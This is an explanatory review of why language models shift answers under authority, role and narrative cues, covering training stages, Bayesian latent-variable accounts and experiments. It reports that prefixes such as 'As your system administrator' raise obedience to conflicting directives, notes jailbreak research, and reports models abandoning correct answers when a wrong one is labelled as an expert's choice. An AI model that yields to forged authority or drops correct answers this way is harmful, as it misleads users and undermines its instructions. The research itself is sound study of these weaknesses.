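# Why language models respond to authority, role assignment and narrative distance

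## What are authority, role and narrative cues, and how is a language model trained?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting what comes next. Their answers depend on the question and on the cues around it: who vouches for a claim (authority), whom the model is told to speak as (role), and whether the request is part of a piece of fiction (narrative). Changing only these cues often changes the answer. The leading explanation is that, in human writing, different cues tend to be followed by different text, so a model that learns to predict human writing learns to use them. Later training can strengthen, weaken or redirect this tendency.

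Suppose a user asks a language model whether a bowling ball or a leaf lands first when someone drops both at the same moment in a vacuum chamber. They land together, because there is no air to slow the leaf. The user can ask the question alone or add a note, "According to the verified source, the answer is the bowling ball." The prompt can also begin by telling the model to answer as a seven-year-old who has never had a physics lesson. Or it can be the start of a story in which Pat watches the demonstration, with the text stopping at "Pat predicts that" for the model to complete.

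The physics is the same each time, but how we should judge the answer "the bowling ball" changes. It is wrong as a reply to the plain question. It is still wrong after the note, though repeating it is an understandable mistake for a reader who trusts verified sources. From a seven-year-old it is roughly what we would expect, and from Pat it depends on who Pat is. Whether a changed answer is a fault therefore depends on what the person asking wanted, which the wording may not make clear.

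### The three cues

An *authority cue* is wording that presents a speaker or a source as expert, official, verified or senior. The note in the example follows a template that Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compare with a user's own claim to expertise: "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]." The templates differ only in who endorses the answer. This difference matters because deferring to a page returned by a search tool is quite different from deferring to a stranger who mentions a degree.

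*Role assignment* is wording that tells the model who it is or whom to speak as. Developers commonly assign roles, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts and sorted their contents into seven recurring topics, including the AI's role and identity. Their examples of roles are a helpful assistant, a writing tutor and a customer service representative.

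*Narrative distance* is how far a text places its content from a direct, sincere statement or request. A quotation creates a little distance, a hypothetical somewhat more, and a character's speech in a story more still. In an example from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), a version of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, continued a scene in which a character named Pat predicts how a ball and a leaf will fall in a demonstration. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then, in the narrator's voice, called the prediction incorrect and explained why. The false prediction and its correction don't contradict each other, because only the correction is the narrator's claim.

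All this wording fits what Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, call pragmatic framing, which changes how someone makes a request but not what they request. That seems roughly right, but the distinction is less clear in some cases. Answering as a child is arguably a different task from simply answering, and a verified source's endorsement appears to be evidence, which a sensible reader would weigh. Treating the note about the bowling ball as mere framing therefore assumes that the model should ignore it.

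Real prompts usually combine these cues. One prefix in the collection of Geng and colleagues begins "You are a dutiful character in this story", which both assigns a role and opens a fiction. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, found a role in 28.4% of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, and it usually came first. One of their examples makes the model a content advisor for a technology blog, then supplies background, steps to follow, restrictions, an output format and two sample answers. If that prompt gets a better or worse reply than a bare question, nobody can tell from the reply which part caused the difference. Geng and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. That research combined role assignments with stories and formatting changes, so no one could separate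 their effects.

### Predicting the next token

A model does not handle text letter by letter or sentence by sentence. It works in tokens, and a token, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines it, is a word or part of a word. For Andreas a language model is formally nothing more than a conditional distribution over the next token given the ones before it:

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all the probability should go to "time" after "the ball and the leaf land at the same", but it spreads over many tokens after "Pat predicts that the". To write, the program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

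In the formula, everything in the prompt goes to the right of the bar as one sequence of earlier tokens. That sequence includes the question, the note about a verified source and the sentence about a seven-year-old, and the formula doesn't separate the question from the cues around it. The model has to learn to treat those cues as irrelevant.

*Pretraining* is the first training phase, and by far the largest in text. The developer takes a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour, written θ) so that it predicts each token from the ones before. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, training seeks the weights that maximise

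J(θ) = E[ Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

where E is the average over texts in the corpus and the sum runs over the tokens of each text. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A model that gave probability 0.5 to the token that really came next scores about −0.7 for it, and a model that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6. Truth appears nowhere in the expression. If nine writers in ten who finish a certain sentence finish it wrongly, the best-scoring prediction puts nine tenths of the probability on the error.

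A model at this point, before any further training, is a *base model*. It continues text, including questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. When Lambert had Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, complete a sentence about the American president in 2006, it named George W. Bush but then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A base model can still serve as a rough assistant without any change to its weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, sometimes after several sample conversations (fourteen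 in one early case), so that a helpful reply becomes the most probable continuation.

### Post-training and the chat format

*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It commonly starts with *instruction tuning*, in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. The formula is the same as in pretraining, except that it maximises the probability of only the response tokens, given the request. Lambert notes that developers leave the request out of the score, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. After this stage, the model answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris."

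*Preference training* uses a different signal. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. In the classic version the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score r, so that

P(chosen response beats rejected one) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore rank responses by what the judges liked, and no particular score marks a correct answer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference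 optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. Lambert stresses that preference training judges a response as a whole, whereas instruction tuning works token by token, and that preference training also shows the model what to avoid. Many developers now add further reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics.

Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. This ratio is not a direct measure of how much each stage influences the model. Lambert points out that a few thousand instruction examples can change a model substantially, and that post-training's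 share of computation has been rising fast.

Post-training also sets a layout for conversations, called the *chat format*, in which each message has a role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the usual roles as system (instructions, persona, tool descriptions), user (input from outside), assistant (the model's earlier output) and tool (results from a search engine or other program). *Role markers* are special tokens or tags that show where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. Each developer chooses its own markers, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records quite different token sequences for the same role across model families.

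In Lambert's example, a system message tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Software joins the two messages into a single sequence of tokens, with markers around each message, and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn at the end. The model continues from there until it produces the token that closes the turn. So an assistant is still a next-token predictor continuing a document, though training has made one character, the Assistant, its default speaker. The markers and the wording inside each message both give a chat model evidence about who is talking, but anyone can write "I am the system administrator" in a user's turn.

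In current practice, these stages overlap more than their names suggest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, documents six open models in unusual detail. The pretraining data included instruction-following examples, and other models had written some ten trillion tokens of it. Between pretraining and post-training, the team ran a middle phase of about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest model, with part of the material in chat format. Even the base version of such a model has therefore been trained on assistant-style replies as well as ordinary human writing.

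### The explanation, in a form that can fail

The claim under examination is that cues change a model's outputs because they appeared with different continuations in the training text. Among training texts that resemble a question q, those with a cue c continue with an answer y more or less often than those without c. The model has learned this difference, so adding c to the prompt shifts its probability for y in the same direction.

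Stated this way, the claim makes predictions that could turn out to be false. If writers who mention a verified source go on to dispute it as often as they accept it, a model should not have learned from them to defer. Base models should show at least a rough form of the effect before anyone has trained them to be helpful. Changing the pretraining text should change the effect, and meaningless padding of the same length as the cue should not produce it. The claim's weak point is the word "resemble". Probably no one has ever written the question about the leaf together with that exact note about a verified source, so the model must be generalising from other texts, and a defender of the claim who can freely choose which texts count as similar can make almost any result fit.

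A second way to make the claim unfalsifiable is to say that models produce "acceptable" continuations without specifying which of two senses is meant. A continuation can be acceptable because it is *probable in the corpus*, which is what pretraining selects for, or because *post-training rewarded it*. Neither sense requires it to be true. Instruction tuning also uses a probability formula, but it belongs with the second sense because people or programs selected the responses for their quality. A continuation can easily be acceptable in one sense but not the other. After "What is the capital of France?", a second quiz question is probable, but no developer would reward it. A courteous refusal, or an answer broken into headed lists, can earn a high reward even though web pages rarely continue that way.

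If a chat model repeats the verified source's wrong answer about the bowling ball, it may be because reference works and news reports generally agree with the sources they cite. It may also be because post-training favoured answers that stick to the supplied material. Türkoğlu notes that when OpenAI's researchers tested InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on summaries and question answering, they counted any information absent from the supplied text as hallucination. Training towards that standard would teach deference to documents even if web text did not. Calling deference "the acceptable continuation" doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, which call for different remedies (changing the pretraining text for the first, changing the rewards for the second) and imply different behaviour in base models.

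Researchers trace a model's behaviour to features of the input, the training data, or components inside the network, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025). The statistical explanation includes a claim about each of these and would need evidence for all three.

On the input side, an experiment must show that the cue itself affects behaviour. It has to hold the question and the endorsed answer fixed, change only the cue, and compare the result with the effect of a neutral addition of similar length. Observing real prompts is not enough, because they mix cues.

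The next step is to show that the effect comes from the training data. Finding that a cue and a kind of continuation occur together in the corpus suggests this, but training on altered text and checking whether the behaviour changes to match gives stronger evidence. At a minimum, a base model should be compared with its post-trained version. Without such tests, a real behavioural effect could come entirely from rewards during post-training.

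Last, if the model has learned to use authority as a signal, there has to be a mechanism inside the network. Some pattern of activity should vary with the authority of the source across different wordings and topics, and changing that pattern should change the answer even when the prompt stays the same. A correlation between the pattern and the cue would not be enough, because a network can register the word "verified" without it affecting what the network writes next.

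## Why would predicting text make a model sensitive to such cues?

The texts in a pretraining corpus come from many kinds of writer, and the writers disagree. Medical handbooks, folk tales, forum arguments and advertisements all go in, mostly without a label that identifies them. A model that has to predict the next token therefore does better if it uses the text so far as evidence about what kind of text it is. We can write this as a sum:

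p(next | context) = Σ_z p(next | z, context) · p(z | context)

Here z is a *latent variable*, something the text doesn't state but that shaped it, such as who wrote it or what kind of document it is. For each possible z, the formula takes the probability the next token would have if that z were the true one, and weights it by how probable that z is given the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

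p(z | context) ∝ p(context | z) · p(z)

The *prior* p(z) is how common documents of kind z are, and the *likelihood* p(context | z) is how probable the text so far would be in such a document. On this account, mentioning an expert or a witch matters because it changes p(z | context), the probability that the document is of kind z given the text so far.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a corpus is 30% medical reference works and 70% folk tales. The question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is followed by "no" 90% of the time in the reference works and 30% of the time in the tales. These figures are invented. If nothing indicates which kind of document the question is in, the probability of "no" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48.

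A line naming a rheumatologist might have probability 0.05 in a reference work and 0.005 in a tale. If such a line comes before the question, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for a reference work and 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035 for a tale. The probability that this is a reference work rises to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.0035), or about 0.81, and the probability of "no" becomes 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.3, or about 0.79. A line naming a witch, with probability 0.0005 in a reference work and 0.02 in a tale, has the opposite effect. The last row of the table combines both lines, assuming they occur independently within each kind of document.

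| Line before the question | p(reference work) | p("no") |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Names a rheumatologist | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Names a witch | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Names both | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The line makes "no" more likely because it is ten times as probable in the kind of document where the answer is usually "no". The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are the same in every row, and nothing the model has stored about knuckles or arthritis has changed. The effect doesn't depend on any respect for rheumatologists either.

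Because only that ratio matters, a line that is equally common in both kinds of document has no effect, however impressive it sounds. A cue can also change the answer only where the answer's probability differs between the kinds of document. Here the change in p("no") is always 0.6 times the change in p(reference work), because 0.6 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. For many tokens there is no difference. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example "Yesterday, the weather was", which "nice" or "bad" may follow but "cat" will not, whatever the document. Its mathematical model of text therefore has one part for short-range linguistic patterns and another for the document's latent context.

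The example lets the cue affect the answer only through z, but in the full formula the context also appears inside p(next | z, context). A reference work that names a rheumatologist to correct a mistake will continue differently from one that cites the same person with approval, although both are reference works.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

None of this shows that a neural network trained on unlabelled text would learn to use z. Andreas argues that it can, and that language models predicting text sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, which then influence what the models write. The argument starts with authors, who have various beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write. The corpus contains only their writing, but because each document came from a particular author, its parts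 tend to be consistent with each other even when the corpus as a whole is full of contradictions.

Andreas tested this on an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. The three types are equally common, and each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots) to predict them, without indicating who wrote each one.

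The articles that the trained network generated looked like the work of individual authors: 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article, and it recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. That is probably close to the best possible accuracy. If the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, a perfect reader could misjudge an article after five statements only if its O-type author happened to draw all five from one set. This happens in one in 16 O-type articles, and O-type authors write a third of all articles, so a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

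To check that the network used this information, Andreas also started it from the average internal state for A-type articles. It then produced A-type statements in 89% of samples and O-type statements in the rest. So in this small world, the network had learned a variable for the author that affected what it wrote.

That world is very small, though, and Andreas built the three types into it. Andreas also describes a more natural case, a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on a recurrent network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. Although the network was trained without star ratings, the unit's value predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. When the experimenters fixed the unit at an extreme value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. Reviews suit this kind of learning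 because opinions differ sharply between reviewers but hardly at all within a review.

Evidence from large models of that time is less conclusive. The example of Pat the physicist fits the account, since the word "physicist" makes some continuations more probable. But the other version, in which the narrator corrects Pat's mistake, requires more than one variable for "the author". It needs at least one for the narrator and one for the character. The model was also a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so the example can't show what pretraining alone would do.

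Andreas's other example comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, models answered about 38% truthfully, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, as we might expect if they were better at imitating the internet. A prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had deliberated carefully, raised the figure to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions. But the helpful prompt combined a title, a stated wish to be truthful and a set of truthful sample answers, so we can't tell how much the title contributed.

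Andreas is cautious about this because the experiments found only narrow aspects of belief and intention, each useful for a particular task, and because networks that learn latent variables without labels often learn the wrong ones. Marks and colleagues later applied the same idea to trained assistants in their persona selection model.

### Examples in the prompt as evidence

A mathematical version of the account came out of research on *in-context learning*, GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it put the highest probability on "Polish". Nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples, which are rare in ordinary writing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that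 the model infers a latent concept that the examples share (here, the pattern of a short biography) and continues accordingly, as it does with any document. A 2023 survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credits the paper with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning.

In their setting, a writer produces each pretraining document by first drawing a concept θ, which plays the part of z, and then generating tokens from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The concept fixes how probable each move is. A prompt consists of n independent examples of one concept θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one is proportional to

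exp(n · rₙ(θ))

where rₙ(θ) is the average, per example, of the log of the likelihood ratio between θ and θ*. If rₙ settles at a negative number for every wrong concept, all their weights shrink exponentially, and the prediction converges on the best answer under θ*. The invented example behaves in the same way. One hint that favours reference works by ten to one takes their probability from 0.30 to 0.81, and three independent hints of that strength would take it to 0.998.

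Prompts made of several examples don't read like ordinary text. In a biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist", but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", the start of the next example. Each transition between examples is therefore slightly misleading evidence about the concept they share. Xie and colleagues proved that inference still succeeds if the tokens within each example provide more information about the concept than the transitions remove, which is why longer examples help.

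The proof makes several assumptions. The model must fit the distribution of its training text exactly. The delimiter must not be much more likely under one concept than another, and examples must begin roughly as text after a delimiter usually does. Every possibility must have a nonzero probability. The prompt's concept must also be one of those in the pretraining data, which matters most for unusual cues. If no document in the corpus resembles a rheumatologist's testimony inside a witch's tale, the theorem does not cover how a model will continue one.

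Xie and colleagues built a synthetic corpus on this plan, with five concepts and about ten million tokens, and trained small transformers and recurrent networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when the moves between tokens were random, or when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training text. These failures are better evidence than the successes, because they show that in-context learning depended on the mixture of concepts. But the trained networks also departed from the theory. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas an ideal reasoner who knew that the examples were independent would ignore their order.

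Applying these results to authority cues requires a further step. The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, but a name like Professor Smith is only one short hint. With one hint, the prior still strongly affects the prediction, and nobody has a list of the priors that a large model learned from the web.

### Do large models update like Bayesians?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, answered no. Their test starts from a simple requirement. Show a model 50 flips of a biased coin and ask for the probability that the next one is heads. Then have it generate some further flips of its own before it gives the probability. The invented flips contain no information about the coin, so averaged over many repetitions the prediction should stay where it was:

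p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian who treats the order of the flips as irrelevant must satisfy it. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. When the models generated 25 more flips, most stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures from that range became common when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a clinical example written in plain language. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis.

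That seems right for exact Bayesian inference on independent data. It matters less for cues, because sentences in prose depend on one another. A perfect Bayesian reader would treat a witch's remark followed by a rheumatologist's correction differently from the same two passages in reverse order. Falck and colleagues deliberately chose synthetic data so that they would have a known right answer, and they name its distance from ordinary language tasks as the main limitation of their work.

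Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a test closer to ordinary use. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which counts against the Bayesian reading, and then levelled off. Levelling off is necessary for coherent beliefs but doesn't prove that the model has them. Most users also see only the first answer, before the probabilities settle.

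Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often start with a badly wrong prior about a coin, then update on the flips in a broadly Bayesian way. Flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If this carries over to people, who are far more complex than coins, a few sentences in an expert's manner might influence a model more than the word "expert" does.

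Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, and measure how much the errors worsen prediction. After 256 observations, two Qwen2.5 models lost between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction compared with the ideal Bayesian, after the researchers mixed in a 1% uniform guess to rule out extreme errors. This is small compared with the one-bit loss from predicting a fair coin. They also tested whether the models' predictions just match the frequencies seen so far. With few observations, the models were closer to the Bayesian answer, which leaves some probability for symbols that have not yet appeared. With many observations, the two predictions converge, so the comparison can't distinguish between the explanations.

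*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a different kind of failure, in which models had to update explicit probabilities from a series of experimental results. Without a reasoning phase, models made large errors, and their success at identifying the right hypothesis fell at least 30% short of an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning switched on, recent models got simple cases almost exactly right, and one that could also run code handled cases with no exact solution. These results don't count for or against the latent-variable account, because working through Bayes' rule in writing is a separate task. A network could be poor at it while its next-token probabilities still moved in the right direction when a rheumatologist appeared in the text.

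A side result from Filbry and colleagues is more relevant. They asked models for the probabilities of logically related events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers violated the rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for nearly every model and rule, but the rate for the best models fell to 10% or less when they asked in one conversation. They attribute the difference to the lack of any lasting representation shared between conversations. We would expect something similar if a model is a mixture of authors, because each new prompt sets its own weights on the possible authors, who may disagree.

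The closest test of the account on personas is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no questions about a speaker's attitudes, each answered as a certain persona would answer, and measured how probable that persona's answer to a new question became. They modelled the log odds of the persona as

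log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b stands for the prior, and γ and α set how much each example counts. A further term covered interventions on the network's internal activity. The result is an S-shaped curve, in which behaviour hardly changes, then changes quickly, then levels off. Predictions for intervention strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98.

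This result strongly supports the Bayesian reading, with some qualifications. Under Bayes' rule, independent examples should all count equally, which would make α zero. Bigelow and colleagues kept the Bayesian form but added a correction that makes later examples count for less, because earlier work had found that they do. They also fitted four numbers to the data, and their model describes averages better than individual responses.

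The explanation of cue effects can still hold despite most of these failures. It requires only that a cue shift the answer towards the documents it usually accompanies, and that the shift be larger when the cue distinguishes those documents more strongly. This is a much weaker requirement than exact arithmetic. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also separates a model's behaviour from exact inference, which it treats as the ideal. It splits a model's error into the model's distance from the best possible Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty about the task that even that predictor would have.

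### Good prediction without a stored author

Even if a model predicts as a Bayesian would, it need not contain anything that corresponds to an author. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to extract themes from a model's output, and explicitly does not assume that the model represents the latent concept.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out a case in which the two come apart. In their synthetic corpus a document has one of D topics, each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for K words, and the words of a document are independent draws from its topic. One way to predict the next word is to store all D topics, work out which one the document probably has, and average accordingly. This is the latent-variable formula. The other way ignores the topics and counts:

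p(next word is a) = (times a has appeared + 1) / (words so far + K)

If the vocabulary has four words and three of a document's first six words are "joint", the next word is "joint" with probability (3 + 1) / (6 + 4) = 0.4. This counting rule stores no topics, but it gives the best possible Bayesian prediction for a document on a topic nobody has seen before.

Small transformers learned both methods. When there were many topics, they learned the counting rule first and switched to stored topics only when the number of training words exceeded roughly D × K, the number of probabilities to learn. After the switch, they did worse on unfamiliar topics. So we can't tell from Bayesian-looking behaviour whether a network has stored kinds of document.

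But counting alone could not produce the effect in the knuckle example. Under the rule, each appearance of "rheumatologist" makes that word more probable and every other word slightly less so, including "no". For a profession to change the answer to a medical question, the network must have learned some connection between different words. That connection could run through a representation of something like an author, or it could consist of many direct associations, such as those between medical titles and sober answers. The two may be hard to tell apart from the network's output, so Andreas's intervention on its internal state is stronger evidence than matching behaviour alone.

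### What can z be?

The formula at the start of this account is an identity that holds for any probabilities over text and any definition of z, so no experiment could refute it. Someone who picks z after seeing whether a model deferred to a verified source can explain either result.

The account becomes testable when the same z has to explain more than one answer. In the knuckle example, the line about a rheumatologist raised the probability of a reference work to 0.81, and that probability applies to every other question too. If reference works answer "yes" to a second question 80% of the time and tales 20% of the time, the same line should bring "yes" to 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.2, or about 0.69. It should also shift the vocabulary, the layout and the habit of citing studies, all by amounts set by the same 0.81. A model whose answer shifted on the first question but not on the second would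 contradict this two-document version. Adding a third kind of document could make the account fit that result, but each such addition brings new numbers that need independent evidence.

That support was available in Andreas's encyclopedia and in the synthetic corpora because the experimenters had written the list of authors or concepts, but no such list exists for web text.

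## How much do authority cues change what models do?

Adding "As your supervisor" to a request introduces an authority, but it also makes the prompt longer, puts extra words next to one part of it, and may give the model information about the task. A fair comparison therefore needs neutral text of the same length in the same place, and a task that the cue doesn't change.

### Separating the task from its framing

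Geng and colleagues came close to this by dividing each prompt into a directive, which states the task, and a prefix of 3 to 19 words that would suit any task. Models follow a single harmless directive nearly every time, so a prefix can barely increase compliance. They therefore gave each model two contradictory directives, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces productivity, and put the prefix before the second. They wrote 50 such pairs and 400 prefixes, sorted the prefixes into 13 strategies under four broad mechanisms, and counted how often five open-weight chat models followed only the directive with the prefix.

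| Text before the second directive | Followed only that directive | Tried to follow both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 87.2% |
| Nonsense text | 26.3% | 42.3% |
| Narrative | 37.8% | 40.4% |
| Emotional | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Social contract (favours, rapport, consensus) | 45.4% | 27.3% |
| Hierarchical | 55.1% | 21.8% |

Hierarchical wording produced a rise of 51 points, but meaningless text in the same position produced a rise of more than 22, so we estimate that the meaning of the wording added roughly 29 points. After the meaningless text, the two Qwen models followed the second directive alone 42.1% of the time and sometimes copied the text into their answers as a heading.

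The hierarchical group also combines different kinds of prefix. Averaged over the five models, prefixes in which the speaker claims power over the model ("As your system administrator") reached 62%, and blunt commands such as "Make this the sole focus right now" reached 57%. But that command doesn't mention authority, and it arguably changes the task by telling the model which of the two directives to carry out. The prefixes closest to an expert's backing, such as "This request has executive sponsorship", reached only 45%. Fictional role-play was about the same, at 47%, and reminding the model of past favours was highest, at 63%. Hypotheticals were lowest, at 25%, no higher than nonsense prefixes.

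The ranking of the strategies was similar across models (concordance of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the smallest model, Mistral-7B, fitted it less well. The sizes of the effects are less certain. When the prefix came before the first directive, models tried to follow both directives in more than 60% of cases, and the choice of prefix made much less difference. Geng and colleagues also think their short, general prefixes underestimate the effect of narrative framing, because much of a story's effect comes from details that fit the request.

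### Credentials and orders

These results concern which instruction a model obeys. Whether a model defers to another's judgement is a separate question, which sociologists have long studied in people. In a 1972 study, Berger and colleagues found that military rank affected who deferred to whom in a visual judgement task, even though rank was irrelevant to the task. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted that design to pairs of models. Each model rated how favourable a film review was, read a description of its partner, saw the partner's rating and could then revise its own. Barkett counted a move towards the partner's rating as deference. The asymmetry is the low-status model's deference rate minus the high-status model's.

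In a pilot, the descriptions gave credentials, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience. The two models' deference rates differed by 6 percentage points (p = .23, so chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly a quarter of the time). Barkett then rewrote the descriptions to make one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and to state whose judgement takes precedence. With two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the senior copy deferred in 24% of trials and the junior copy in 59%, a difference of 35 points (p < .001). When both copies had equal status, they deferred in 42.5% and 44.1% of trials.

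Barkett concludes that models respond mainly to instructions about whose view counts, and much less to social signals. Barkett reasons that people in human writing defer to someone with a doctorate without anyone stating a rule, so a model that had learned social deference from that writing should have responded to the credentials. The second version did state a rule, and a model trained to follow instructions would obey it whatever it had learned about hierarchies.

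This is a reasonable argument, but the contrast between 6 and 35 points overstates the evidence for it. The main experiment had about 500 trials per condition, enough to distinguish an asymmetry of 1.6 points from zero. The pilot's 6 points were not distinguishable from zero, which suggests that its sample was much smaller and that it may well have missed a modest effect of credentials. The rewritten descriptions also introduced the job titles and the rule about precedence together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Compared with equal status, the senior model's deference fell by 18 points while the junior model's rose by 15, so more than half of the asymmetry came from telling a model that it was in charge.

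Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal status, each model deferred in about three quarters of trials, and giving the weaker model the senior title made almost no difference. Barkett takes this to mean that differences in capability override status. The result could also reflect how often the models agreed to begin with. A model can't move towards a rating it already shares, and two copies of the same model probably agree more often than two different models do. Mixed pairs would then have more chances to defer, which would explain why both models' rates rose. If capability were the cause, mainly the weaker model's rate should have risen.

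### A bare label on an answer

Exam questions test more clearly whether a title can influence a model without a rule. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They picked one wrong option per question in advance and added a sentence saying who had chosen it. When a model had answered correctly without any cue, adding "A subject expert chose option X" moved its answer to that wrong option 41.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for "Most people who saw this question chose option X." The rate for the expert cue ranged from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma.

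Neither sentence tells the model to give the source any weight, so instruction-following in Barkett's sense can't easily explain the gap between them. The 41.1% needs some care because Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning where they could and don't report how often a neutral filler sentence moved answers to the same wrong option. The results also varied widely by language. Averaged over four kinds of source, Claude switched its answer on 3.8% of the English questions but on 20% or more of those in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu.

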